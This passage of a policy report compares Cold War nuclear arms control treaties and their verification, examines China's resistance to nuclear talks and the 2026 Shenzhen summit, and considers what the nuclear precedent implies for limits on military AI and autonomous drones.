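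Soviet negotiators accepted low limits on missile defenses in principle in 1970. Defense Secretary Laird and his deputy, Packard, then came to believe that Congress would pay for four sites, and American negotiators spent much of 1971 asking for a four-to-one advantage, then two-to-one. The Soviets insisted on equality, and Nixon eventually concluded that nothing else was negotiable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave each country two sites, later reduced to one. It also allowed research and some testing, and either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. These provisions suited officials who expected to discard the limits one day. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001.

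In a 2021 essay for CSBA, a defence research institute in Washington, Eric Edelman argues that Nixon sought both 1972 agreements largely because Vietnam was draining American resources. But Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, points out that the treaties did not lower American military spending, and that presidents often promised the Senate full funding for new weapons to win support. SALT I also did not limit warheads, and both sides responded by putting more of them on each missile.

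### Inspections at the factory gate

Satellites were much less useful against the Soviet SS-20, a medium-range missile on a mobile launcher that crews could hide or move at night. The United States planned to respond by deploying new missiles in Western Europe, some of which would give Soviet leaders very little warning of an attack. Talks on limiting these weapons collapsed in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

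American officials at first wanted the right to inspect "anytime, anywhere". Then they considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar in American factories. The CIA recommended having no inspections at all. Others in Washington called the original idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors demand to see a breakfast cereal plant.

Soviet leaders were reconsidering too. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that foreign inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians overruled him. They had come to suspect that the armed forces were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, and that exposing these might embarrass generals but would not help the United States win a war.

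The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 gave each side the right to monitor one missile factory permanently. The Soviet factory also made the SS-25, a permitted missile with the same first stage as the banned SS-20. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could check the size of the second stage without opening the container. It could identify a banned missile while revealing very little about a permitted one. Both governments knew that some cheating might go undetected, but they accepted the treaty and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

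Coe and Vaynman use the two rounds of INF talks to show that a deal became possible once inspections threatened fewer secrets. The disagreement over inspections was still delaying the treaty less than a month before the signing, but it was probably not the main reason the talks collapsed in 1983. The two sides had not yet agreed on how many missiles each could keep, and Moscow wanted to count British and French weapons too. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted an agreement more than earlier Soviet leaders had, which may be one reason his government decided inspections were harmless.

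### A Soviet breach, and START

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, because a radar further inland could help guide missile defences. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation but stayed in the treaty, and warned that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviets had dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

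Two years later the countries signed START, which limited each to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Verification relied on satellites and a dozen kinds of inspection. Edelman, in the CSBA essay, calls Soviet efforts to clean up such violations a prerequisite for the agreements of this period. That may be true of START, but the two sides signed the INF Treaty in 1987, while the radar was still standing. Edelman also argues that INF and START became possible because the quarrel over Europe had largely faded. This also fits START better, since Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe by 1991 but were still there in force in 1987.

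### Which causes mattered?

The table compares the conditions at each step.

| Proposal | Result | Recent scare | Parity in the forces concerned | Acceptable way to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Failed | Hiroshima | No | No |
| Open Skies, 1955 | Failed | No | No | No, since the access was itself the proposal |
| Test ban, 1963 | Signed | Cuban crisis | No | Yes, except underground |
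| Freeze, 1964 | Failed | Cuban crisis | No | No |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Signed | No | Roughly | Yes, mainly satellites |
| INF talks, 1983 | Failed | War scare that autumn | No | No |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Signed | No | No, but both went to zero | Yes, satellites and inspections |
| START, 1991 | Signed | No | Roughly | Yes, satellites and inspections |

Only the last column matches the results in every row, which supports Coe and Vaynman. But the match is partly hindsight, because a way to check counts as "acceptable" if both governments accepted it, and they were more likely to do so when they wanted a deal for other reasons. Satellites are the best evidence that monitoring had an effect of its own, because both countries built them for spying long before they agreed on any limits.

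Fear helps to explain the test ban, but it did not bring agreement on the Baruch Plan after Hiroshima, or on arms control in 1983, one of the most frightening years of the Cold War. Cost was a problem throughout, so it can't by itself explain why talks failed in one year and succeeded in another.

Parity mattered most for treaties that capped the number of weapons. The United States was well ahead when it signed the test ban, and under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Moscow could accept the unequal cuts because neither side would keep any of the banned missiles. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that past arms control succeeded only between equals.

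The search for advantage delayed the ABM negotiations by most of a year, but it also brought Laird and Packard into the coalition that supported a treaty.

### How AI differs from missiles

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz note that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently. At missile bases, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the SS-25, which carried one. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test that would show whether an AI model will make a catastrophic decision in wartime. Researchers can study what happens inside a model, but they don't yet agree on how to interpret it.

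AI does depend on some large objects. Mauricio Baker, in a work that Hatz reviews, argues that governments could make verifying limits on AI about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on computer chips and prepared early. A rival that counted chips would learn more about a country's capacity to train powerful models than about what its drones do in battle. SALT I had a similar but smaller problem, because it limited launchers while the number of warheads kept growing.

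Governments owned every nuclear weapon, even when private contractors built the missiles. A president who had signed a treaty could order the air force to scrap the missiles. Private companies now develop the most advanced AI and sell it to many customers, so limits on the models would also require laws that bind those companies. Finished weapons are easier to limit, since an armed drone belongs to a military unit that has to follow orders.

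The number of countries that make a technology depends on which technology negotiators want to limit. Fujimoto and Benz call China the only AI superpower besides the United States, which would make advanced models somewhat like missiles in 1972, when two countries led. Attack drones with some autonomy are much cheaper, and many countries can build them. Numerical limits would be even harder to set if Russia took part, because parity is much simpler between two countries than among three. If each of three rivals wanted to match the other two combined, no set of numbers could satisfy them all. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the superpowers' treaty-based approach can work among three nuclear "peers" even for nuclear weapons. The last US–Russian limits on those weapons expired in February.

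Nuclear technology has civilian uses, but missiles such as the SS-20 do not, so the superpowers could destroy them without closing power stations. Some military AI is just as specialised, such as software that steers a warhead into a tank, but much of it runs on the same models that businesses use. Alan Hickey, in one of the works in Hatz's review, draws a lesson from the INF Treaty that designers could make restricted systems easier to tell apart from permitted ones. They would have to do this before armies had bought the systems in large numbers, and armies usually have good reasons to make their equipment look alike.

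Missiles also changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, the INF Treaty six and START nine. The United States still deploys a type of missile that entered service in 1970. AI developers may replace their leading models several times in a year, and an army can update a drone's software overnight. A treaty that defined forbidden systems by their technical details could go out of date even faster than the 400-gram limit on explosive bullets did. A rule about which decisions people must make would stay relevant longer, but a rival would find compliance harder to check.

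### Fear and vulnerability

Several of the works that Hatz reviews note that governments have no shared picture of an AI catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. This difference is real, but critics of the analogy sometimes overstate its importance. Everyone had seen what the bomb could do by 1946, yet the superpowers didn't agree on any limits for another 17 years. Leaders are also more worried about AI than they were when most of these works appeared. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' September meeting. But a government that fears losing control of advanced AI may still see little reason to limit its drones.

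Mutual vulnerability is a more serious difference. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. An extra hundred missiles would not have changed that, so neither side risked much by accepting a cap. One work in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers had reached this point, and that the major powers are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean.

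Military AI has not reached a point comparable to nuclear mutual destruction, and perhaps never will. A country that gets far enough ahead might be able to find its rival's submarines or disable its air defences, and nobody knows how large a lead this would take. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed an AI version of mutual destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power deters the others from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. But a government might reasonably doubt that a rival could find and disable its most important computers, and so not be deterred, whereas everyone could be confident that a nuclear missile would do enormous damage.

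### Is the analogy worth using?

Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as their main guide for three reasons. They consider the dangers of advanced military AI comparable in scale to those of nuclear weapons, they think no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could verify, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. The second reason is the best, while the third makes the analogy convenient without making it accurate.

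In Fujimoto and Benz's account, the United States first tried to preserve its nuclear lead, the Soviet Union caught up, both looked for new advantages, and the resulting instability led to arms control. They suggest that replacing "nuclear weapons" with "AI" gives a similar story. The early stages do look similar, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on numbers only after both had secure forces and a way to count them, and AI has no obvious equivalent of either. Fujimoto and Benz accept much of this, writing that the time for AI arms control "may not be now" and recommending confidence-building measures as a start.

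Fujimoto and Benz's own discussion of objections suggests a less encouraging precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention. Biology and AI both involve private companies as well as governments, research skills that are spreading around the world, and technology with mostly civilian uses. After decades of negotiation, the convention still has no verification system, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Software and general-purpose models seem more comparable to biological weapons than to missiles.

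Hatz defends the nuclear analogy on other grounds, arguing that it can be useful even where the technologies differ because it offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, examples of approaches that failed, and evidence that serious governments have considered radical ideas before. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning to any country that hopes its rivals will accept its technological lead as permanent. This argument is persuasive as long as readers don't treat such warnings as forecasts. The Cold War happened only once, and historians might have drawn very different lessons from it if the Soviet Union had had a different leader in 1946 or 1985. Hatz also left out works that argue for extending existing agreements to AI weapons, so the review is a better guide to advanced AI in general than to drones.

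### Agreement without trust

The most transferable lesson of the precedent is that the nuclear agreements did not depend on trust. In Coe and Vaynman's model, quick detection of violations can substitute for it. In 1972, the Soviet government signed both SALT I and the Biological Weapons Convention. It largely kept to SALT I's launcher limits, which American satellites could check, but secretly broke the convention, which had no inspections. The same government signed both, so its trustworthiness can't explain the difference. Detection was probably not the only reason for it, since SALT I also let the Soviet Union keep a huge nuclear force, whereas the convention banned germ weapons entirely.

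For military AI, this means American and Chinese leaders can reach agreements without first becoming friends, but also that friendly meetings are a poor substitute for a way to detect violations. Some kinds of cooperation do require trust. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because experts could not explain it without revealing sensitive information. Sharing methods for making military AI safer could be difficult for the same reason.

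Negotiators can also choose what to limit. In 1972 US and Soviet negotiators counted silos because satellites couldn't count missiles, and in 1963 they left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Both agreements had large gaps, and weapons development continued in the areas they didn't cover. A limit on some visible part of military AI would probably also push competition towards whatever remained uncounted. It could still be worth having if the visible part were the most dangerous.

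Perry World House thinks the use of AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for agreement than either AI or nuclear weapons in general. History gives this idea some support, because nuclear powers are already vulnerable to one another's nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that a country might even insist that its enemies keep humans in charge of their weapons, because it has more to fear from a machine it can't predict than from a hostile general. That would be the kind of shared interest that made the Cold War treaties possible.

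## Why does China resist nuclear arms talks?

China's government says that it stays out of nuclear arms talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that those countries should cut theirs first. Analysts add that inspections would put China at greater risk than its rivals, since a small nuclear force survives partly because an enemy can't find all of it. Chinese officials rarely give this reason. Beijing also ties arms control to its dispute with Washington over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims.

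### How small is China's arsenal?

SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which China had about 620 (SIPRI, 2026). The United States and Russia each had about 3,700 to 4,400 usable warheads, according to a summary of SIPRI's figures in The News. The higher totals usually given in news reports, more than 5,000 each, include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

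China also keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Kristensen and colleagues think about 34 may be on missiles, but call this estimate very uncertain.

| What one counts | China | United States and Russia, each | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 620 | More than 5,000 | 1 to 8 or 9 |
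| Usable stockpile | 620 | 3,700 to 4,400 | 1 to 6 or 7 |
| Deployed warheads | Perhaps 34 | More than 1,700 | 1 to 50 |

China would look like an equal under a treaty that counted launchers, as SALT I did, but like a minor power under one that counted warheads. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, as stating in March 2025 that China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States. Many of those launchers were new silos, and some may have been empty. Defence Industry Europe, citing SIPRI, reports that by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in the north.

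Zhang (2026) notes in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even then it would be only about a quarter the size of the American or Russian stockpile. Earlier Pentagon reports projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, but the Federation of American Scientists says the Pentagon has not repeated this figure since 2022. Trump told American generals on 30 September 2025 that China would be equal within five years. To match even the smaller of the American and Russian stockpiles by then, China would have to add about 600 warheads a year.

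Breaking Defense (2025) reported that China had been adding about 100 nuclear warheads a year since 2023, but SIPRI's latest estimate is only 20 higher than the previous one, according to DW. That increase is well below the roughly 95 a year China would need to reach 1,000 warheads by the start of 2030. These are all outside estimates, because Beijing does not publish its own figures.

### The demand that others cut first

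The fullest official statement of China's position is the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025), the government's first on arms control in 20 years. The government writes that countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. In its view, the other nuclear powers should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

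China has a reasonable objection to any agreement that freezes forces at present levels, because it would make a large American advantage permanent. Japan's naval officers objected to their ratio in the 1920s for the same reason. But the white paper gives no figure for how far the United States and Russia must cut before China would join. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, their stockpiles have already fallen from peaks of about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, respectively, to roughly 4,000 each. China stayed out of the talks throughout that decline and then began to expand its own arsenal. *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) concludes that Beijing has used the "special and primary" formula to avoid serious discussions.

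The government also states that it keeps its forces at the "minimum level" that national security requires. An arsenal that has doubled can still be a minimum if the threat has grown, and in the white paper the government blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for that growth. It objects to American missile defences, to medium-range missiles that the United States has moved into Asia, and to Washington's withdrawal from the ABM and INF treaties. But the government does not explain how many warheads it needs to meet these threats, so nobody outside China can tell how large the arsenal will become.

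### What secrecy protects

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a first strike destroys 95% of the missiles an attacker can locate, and that the attacker's missile defences can stop 20 of those fired in reply. A smaller country might then fear inspectors more than a larger one does, because if inspections revealed where its missiles were, the defences could stop the few that survived a strike.

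| Force before the attack | Missiles that survive | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 200 missiles, half of them hidden | 105 | 85 |
| 200 missiles, none hidden | 10 | 0 |
| 2,000 missiles, none hidden | 100 | 80 |

The country with the smaller arsenal can retaliate about as heavily as the other if half its missiles are hidden. If inspections reveal where all of them are, it can't retaliate at all. It could regain that ability by building 1,800 more missiles, so a country that fears losing it could either keep its missiles hidden or build more.

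Chinese strategists fear that the United States could disarm China in a first strike. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, describes Beijing's alarm at American debates about "nuclear primacy", which means having that ability, and at the official American aim of "damage limitation", which means reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do. The United States regards damage limitation as sensible protection and denies that it plans to fight and win a nuclear war. American officials think China has not explained its nuclear expansion, and suspect that Beijing wants to use nuclear threats to get its way in a conventional war. Zhao presents this partly as a security dilemma, in which steps each side takes to protect itself look threatening to the other. Perkovich also lists survival among the reasons for China's build-up, and notes that American conventional weapons and perhaps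 cyberattacks could threaten China's missiles too.

The white paper reflects this concern only indirectly. The government argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present, and that each country should decide what else to reveal. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks more detail about the arsenal was never likely.

The argument that secrecy helps China's missiles survive an attack is stronger against inspections than against publishing the total number. An attacker who knew the total would know how many missiles it still had to find, but not where to look. The argument also weakens as the arsenal grows. Researchers found the new silo fields in satellite photographs, and a country with hundreds of silos depends less on hiding than one with a few dozen missiles. If Beijing becomes no more open as its forces grow, it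 will seem less likely that survival is its only motive, because secrecy also lets a government expand its forces without having to justify the number.

### The no-first-use pledge

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use them against countries that have none. In 1994 it proposed a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, and it repeated the proposal in July 2024. The government describes its own pledge as the most practical kind of transparency.

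The United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, partly to protect allies such as Japan and South Korea. Pacific Forum's *China and No First Use* objects to China's proposal for mutual no-first-use pledges because they might tempt a country with stronger conventional forces to attack without fear of a nuclear reply. It also calls the proposal a cynical attempt to distract from China's build-up and avoid arms control. The first objection would apply even if China were sincere.

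Storing warheads away from missiles backs up the pledge by making a surprise attack difficult. But inspectors can't verify what a government would do if it were losing a war. In *Implications of Russia's Nuclear Signaling During the Ukraine War*, Zhao (2022) expected Russia's veiled nuclear threats to make the pledge more ambiguous in a conflict over Taiwan.

A change in China's forces may also weaken its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. American intelligence agencies believe that China is developing the ability to launch missiles from its silos on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. The white paper mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response but does not confirm this plan. Launching on warning would be consistent with the pledge if the warning was correct, but after a false alarm China would have used nuclear weapons first.

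### Accusations of secret testing

Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later, in a television interview, he accused China and others of testing in secret. A Chinese spokesperson responded by urging the United States to respect the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and its own moratorium on tests. In the white paper that followed, China said it had always honoured its commitment not to test.

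FDD's *China’s Covert Test May Signal a Shift in Beijing’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) repeats a more specific allegation, first reported by CNN. American agencies reportedly concluded that China carried out a small secret nuclear test in June 2020 to develop new weapons. These might include low-yield warheads for battlefield use, or warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. CNN's report relied on unnamed sources, and small underground explosions are hard to identify from abroad.

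If the charge is true, it would damage China's claim to have the most predictable policy of any nuclear power and support the American view that a promise without inspections is worth little. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Chinese and American officials met quietly that year, on the sidelines of larger international gatherings, to discuss the allegations. Beijing was therefore willing to discuss at least one nuclear dispute with Washington, so long as the meetings stayed out of public view.

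### The talks that stopped in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years on 6 November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met in California. Washington offered ideas for reducing the risk of war, and in January 2024 a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to them (AFP, *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

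On 17 July, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China would hold off on a second round of nuclear arms talks with the United States. He blamed repeated American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Lin said China would keep communicating about arms control if the United States respected its "core interests". The State Department answered that linking arms control to the Taiwan sales made an arms race more likely.

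Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the packages that Washington had approved since the talks:

| Announced | Contents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Military electronics and support | $300 million |
| February 2024 | Military electronics and support | $75 million |
| 5 June 2024 | Parts for F-16 fighters | $300 million |
| 18 June 2024 | Drones and loitering munitions, which circle before diving on a target | $360 million |

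Arms sales were probably not the whole explanation, because only the first package had been announced when the White House was complaining of Beijing's silence in January. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) suspects other reasons too, including disappointing results from earlier talks between the two countries' experts. The sales may have given Beijing a public reason to end talks it already found unrewarding.

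Beijing and Washington also disagree about what such talks are for. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) reports that Chinese officials say the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. This position is closer to that of American sceptics such as Keith Payne than to that of Schelling and Halperin.

### How New START ended

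New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped participating in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but had not formally abandoned its limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year if the United States did the same. Russian officials argued that this required no negotiations. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, suggested that Trump also ask Russia to resume the monitoring.

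Trump turned the offer down. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, complains in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the administration let the treaty expire without trying to negotiate a replacement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that included China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" deal.

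The United States argues that China should be included because American forces may one day have to deter two large nuclear powers at once. Limits that only matched American forces to Russia's would leave the United States with fewer weapons than Russia and China combined. According to Perkovich, this argument does not persuade Russia or China because the United States believes it needs a stronger force than either of them, since each has only one main opponent to deter, and neither is likely to sign a treaty that allows the United States that advantage.

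Simply adding China to New START would not have solved the American problem either. The treaty allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, about 45 times as many as China probably has deployed. *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists before the treaty expired, found it unlikely that China would ever deploy so many and recommended working on ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war instead.

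Perkovich also questions whether recent American invitations were serious. Washington has urged China to join talks on terms it knew Beijing would reject, and the refusal then helped to justify spending on new weapons. Perkovich thinks an offer to discuss limits on American missile defences together with limits on missiles would better test China's willingness to negotiate. China would find such an offer harder to dismiss because it has complained about those defences for years. The United States is instead expanding them through Golden Dome, a planned system with interceptors in space.

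### What the three presidents signed in Shenzhen

Xi, Putin and Trump met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first three-way meeting between leaders of their countries. Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The first three concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies, and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

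The declaration does not limit or freeze any weapons, set a date for the dialogue or mention treaty negotiations. It does not mention AI either, although Putin spoke at the meeting about cooperating on AI governance. Putin later acknowledged that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

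Most of the nuclear language was old. The three countries, with Britain and France, made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, and added that they hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. The five have also discussed nuclear matters regularly since 2010, with few results. The dialogue among the three largest nuclear powers is new, and their leaders have endorsed it in person. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials would stay in contact at working level.

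That morning Trump had told Fox News that China was building nuclear weapons "hot and heavy". According to Trump, the Chinese say they would stop if the United States cut its own arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. Even starting from a stockpile of 3,700, the United States would still have 1,700 warheads after such a cut, nearly three times China's present total.

Xi told the other leaders that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that he also proposed mechanisms for communicating in a crisis and urged the three countries not to challenge one another's "red lines". The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

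### Is Beijing shifting or bargaining?

The omission may mean that China is becoming more flexible. Before the summit, Zhang argued that one meeting could not settle numbers but could establish principles and direct experts to start work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) likewise argued that a commitment from the leaders, with clear instructions to begin expert talks, would be significant. The leaders made the commitment at the summit, but their declaration contains no such instructions. China has nevertheless agreed to a three-way nuclear dialogue after years of refusing three-way talks on reductions. If Trump described the Chinese demand accurately, Beijing has also given a figure of 2,000 weapons, which is easier to negotiate over than "drastic" cuts.

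*Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (Feng, 2026) argues that Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to leave them, to win concessions from Washington. The main evidence is a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which Congress cleared in January but Trump had still not approved by the time of the summit. Trump also hoped to see Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Feng predicted that Xi might suggest the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, which is close to what Trump described.

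The second reading fits the record better. Trump's remarks suggest that Xi left the demand for American cuts out of his public statement but did not drop it. He was hosting the summit and had good reason to keep it friendly. China's written policy has not changed since the white paper. But Feng makes the tactic sound more successful than it has been. When China halted the talks in 2024, the State Department criticised the decision and did not offer to stop the arms sales. Trump may be delaying the Taiwan package for other reasons, including trade.

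Both readings may be partly right, since a government can enter talks to win concessions and later find terms worth agreeing to. If Trump approves the Taiwan package after the nuclear dialogue has begun, and China stays in the talks, the case for a real shift will be much stronger. In early December the three countries had not begun negotiations. Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon, and puts more hope in each side restraining its own forces.

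### What carries over to military AI

China could also demand that the stronger side move first on AI. That principle would be harder to apply to AI than to warheads, because nobody can say that the United States is ahead in military AI by eight to one or any other ratio. The stronger side would also vary by weapon. China makes far more small drones than the United States, so a limit on those might lead Washington to demand that Beijing cut first.

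Chinese policy already links nuclear arms and military AI explicitly, as the white paper lists military AI among the technologies upsetting the balance between attack and defence. If AI helps an enemy find hidden missiles, China will have more reason to keep its nuclear forces secret and to build more of them. It would also have reason to want limits on that use of AI, but negotiating them might require it to discuss how well it can hide its missiles. Secrecy may also protect the AI systems themselves, since an enemy that knows how a drone recognises its targets can work out how to fool it.

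A dispute over Taiwan could stop the AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, as one did the nuclear talks in 2024. The arms packages for Taiwan that year included drones, so a dispute over Taiwan could easily become a dispute about military AI. But Beijing does not always let disputes over Taiwan stop its cooperation with Washington. It sent officials to Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, while the arms sales were continuing, and it agreed to the pledge on human control over nuclear use that November, four months after suspending the nuclear talks. The pledge required no inspections or cuts, so China could accept it without giving up its secrecy or its demand that others move first.

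## What would each power lose by accepting limits?

All three powers would lose something by accepting limits on military AI, even if the others kept every promise. The United States would give up part of its technical lead. China would give up a way to offset American strengths, and Russia would have to restrict weapons in the middle of a war.

These conflicts of interest would remain even if mistrust disappeared. If a perfect inspector could catch every violation without revealing any secrets, a government that still refused to sign would be objecting to the limit itself. Even then, all three governments would probably refuse some of the limits on autonomous weapons that campaigners want.

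### Why jamming favours autonomy

A pilot who flies an attack drone by radio needs to receive its video and send it commands. An enemy can drown out both with noise on the same frequencies. The link is often weakest in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes closest to the jammers protecting its target.

In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the London research institute RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. Software can keep a drone on course after it loses its link to the operator. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington research institute CSIS reported in March 2025 that this software had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If these rough wartime estimates are right, an army without the software would need about five times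 as many drones to do the same damage.

Software can take over navigation, the tracking of a target the pilot has picked, or the choice of target. Only a drone that chooses its own target is an autonomous weapon. Bondar's figures mostly concern navigation and tracking, so an army would lose less than they suggest if a person had to pick each target, provided the pilot can see the target before the link fails. If jamming cuts the link earlier, the drone must choose its own target or be wasted. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets on its own.

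The evidence from in and around the Middle East is thinner. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones in 2020 that could attack without a link to an operator. They did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. In April 2024 Israel jammed satellite navigation over its own cities while it waited for an Iranian attack. Such jamming gives an enemy a reason to build drones that navigate by camera, but not necessarily ones that choose targets. *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, describes the AI-assisted weapons already used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as semi-autonomous.

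Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. Russia and Ukraine have both flown such drones since 2024. The cable leaves the pilot in charge, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. A better link would not help in cyberspace and electronic warfare, where the problem is that people are too slow. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, published an argument that people will have to rely on autonomous systems in both.

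### The American lead

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He described military AI as a race in which the United States must build on its lead. The memo orders officials to make the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and creates a board that can waive internal rules that slow this down. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI may not do what its users intend.

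An agreement that required months of testing before deployment would clash with this policy even if China tested its own systems just as carefully. The memo lists American advantages in computing power, models, private investment, and data from two decades of military operations. A government that believes it has these advantages expects to gain more than its rival from each month of competition, so it would see even a mutual delay as a loss.

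The possibility of a war over Taiwan gives Washington a more specific reason to resist limits. China could fight close to its own coast, while most American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific. In 2023 the Pentagon launched a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's greater numbers. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the region, told the Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to buy time for other forces to arrive.

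A rule that a person must approve every strike would weaken that plan wherever China could jam the links. The rule would also restrict Chinese drones, but an invasion would depend mainly on ships, aircraft and missiles, which the rule would not affect. The United States would lose less if the rule exempted attacks on warships at sea. States concerned mainly about civilians might accept this exemption, since an invasion fleet contains few of them.

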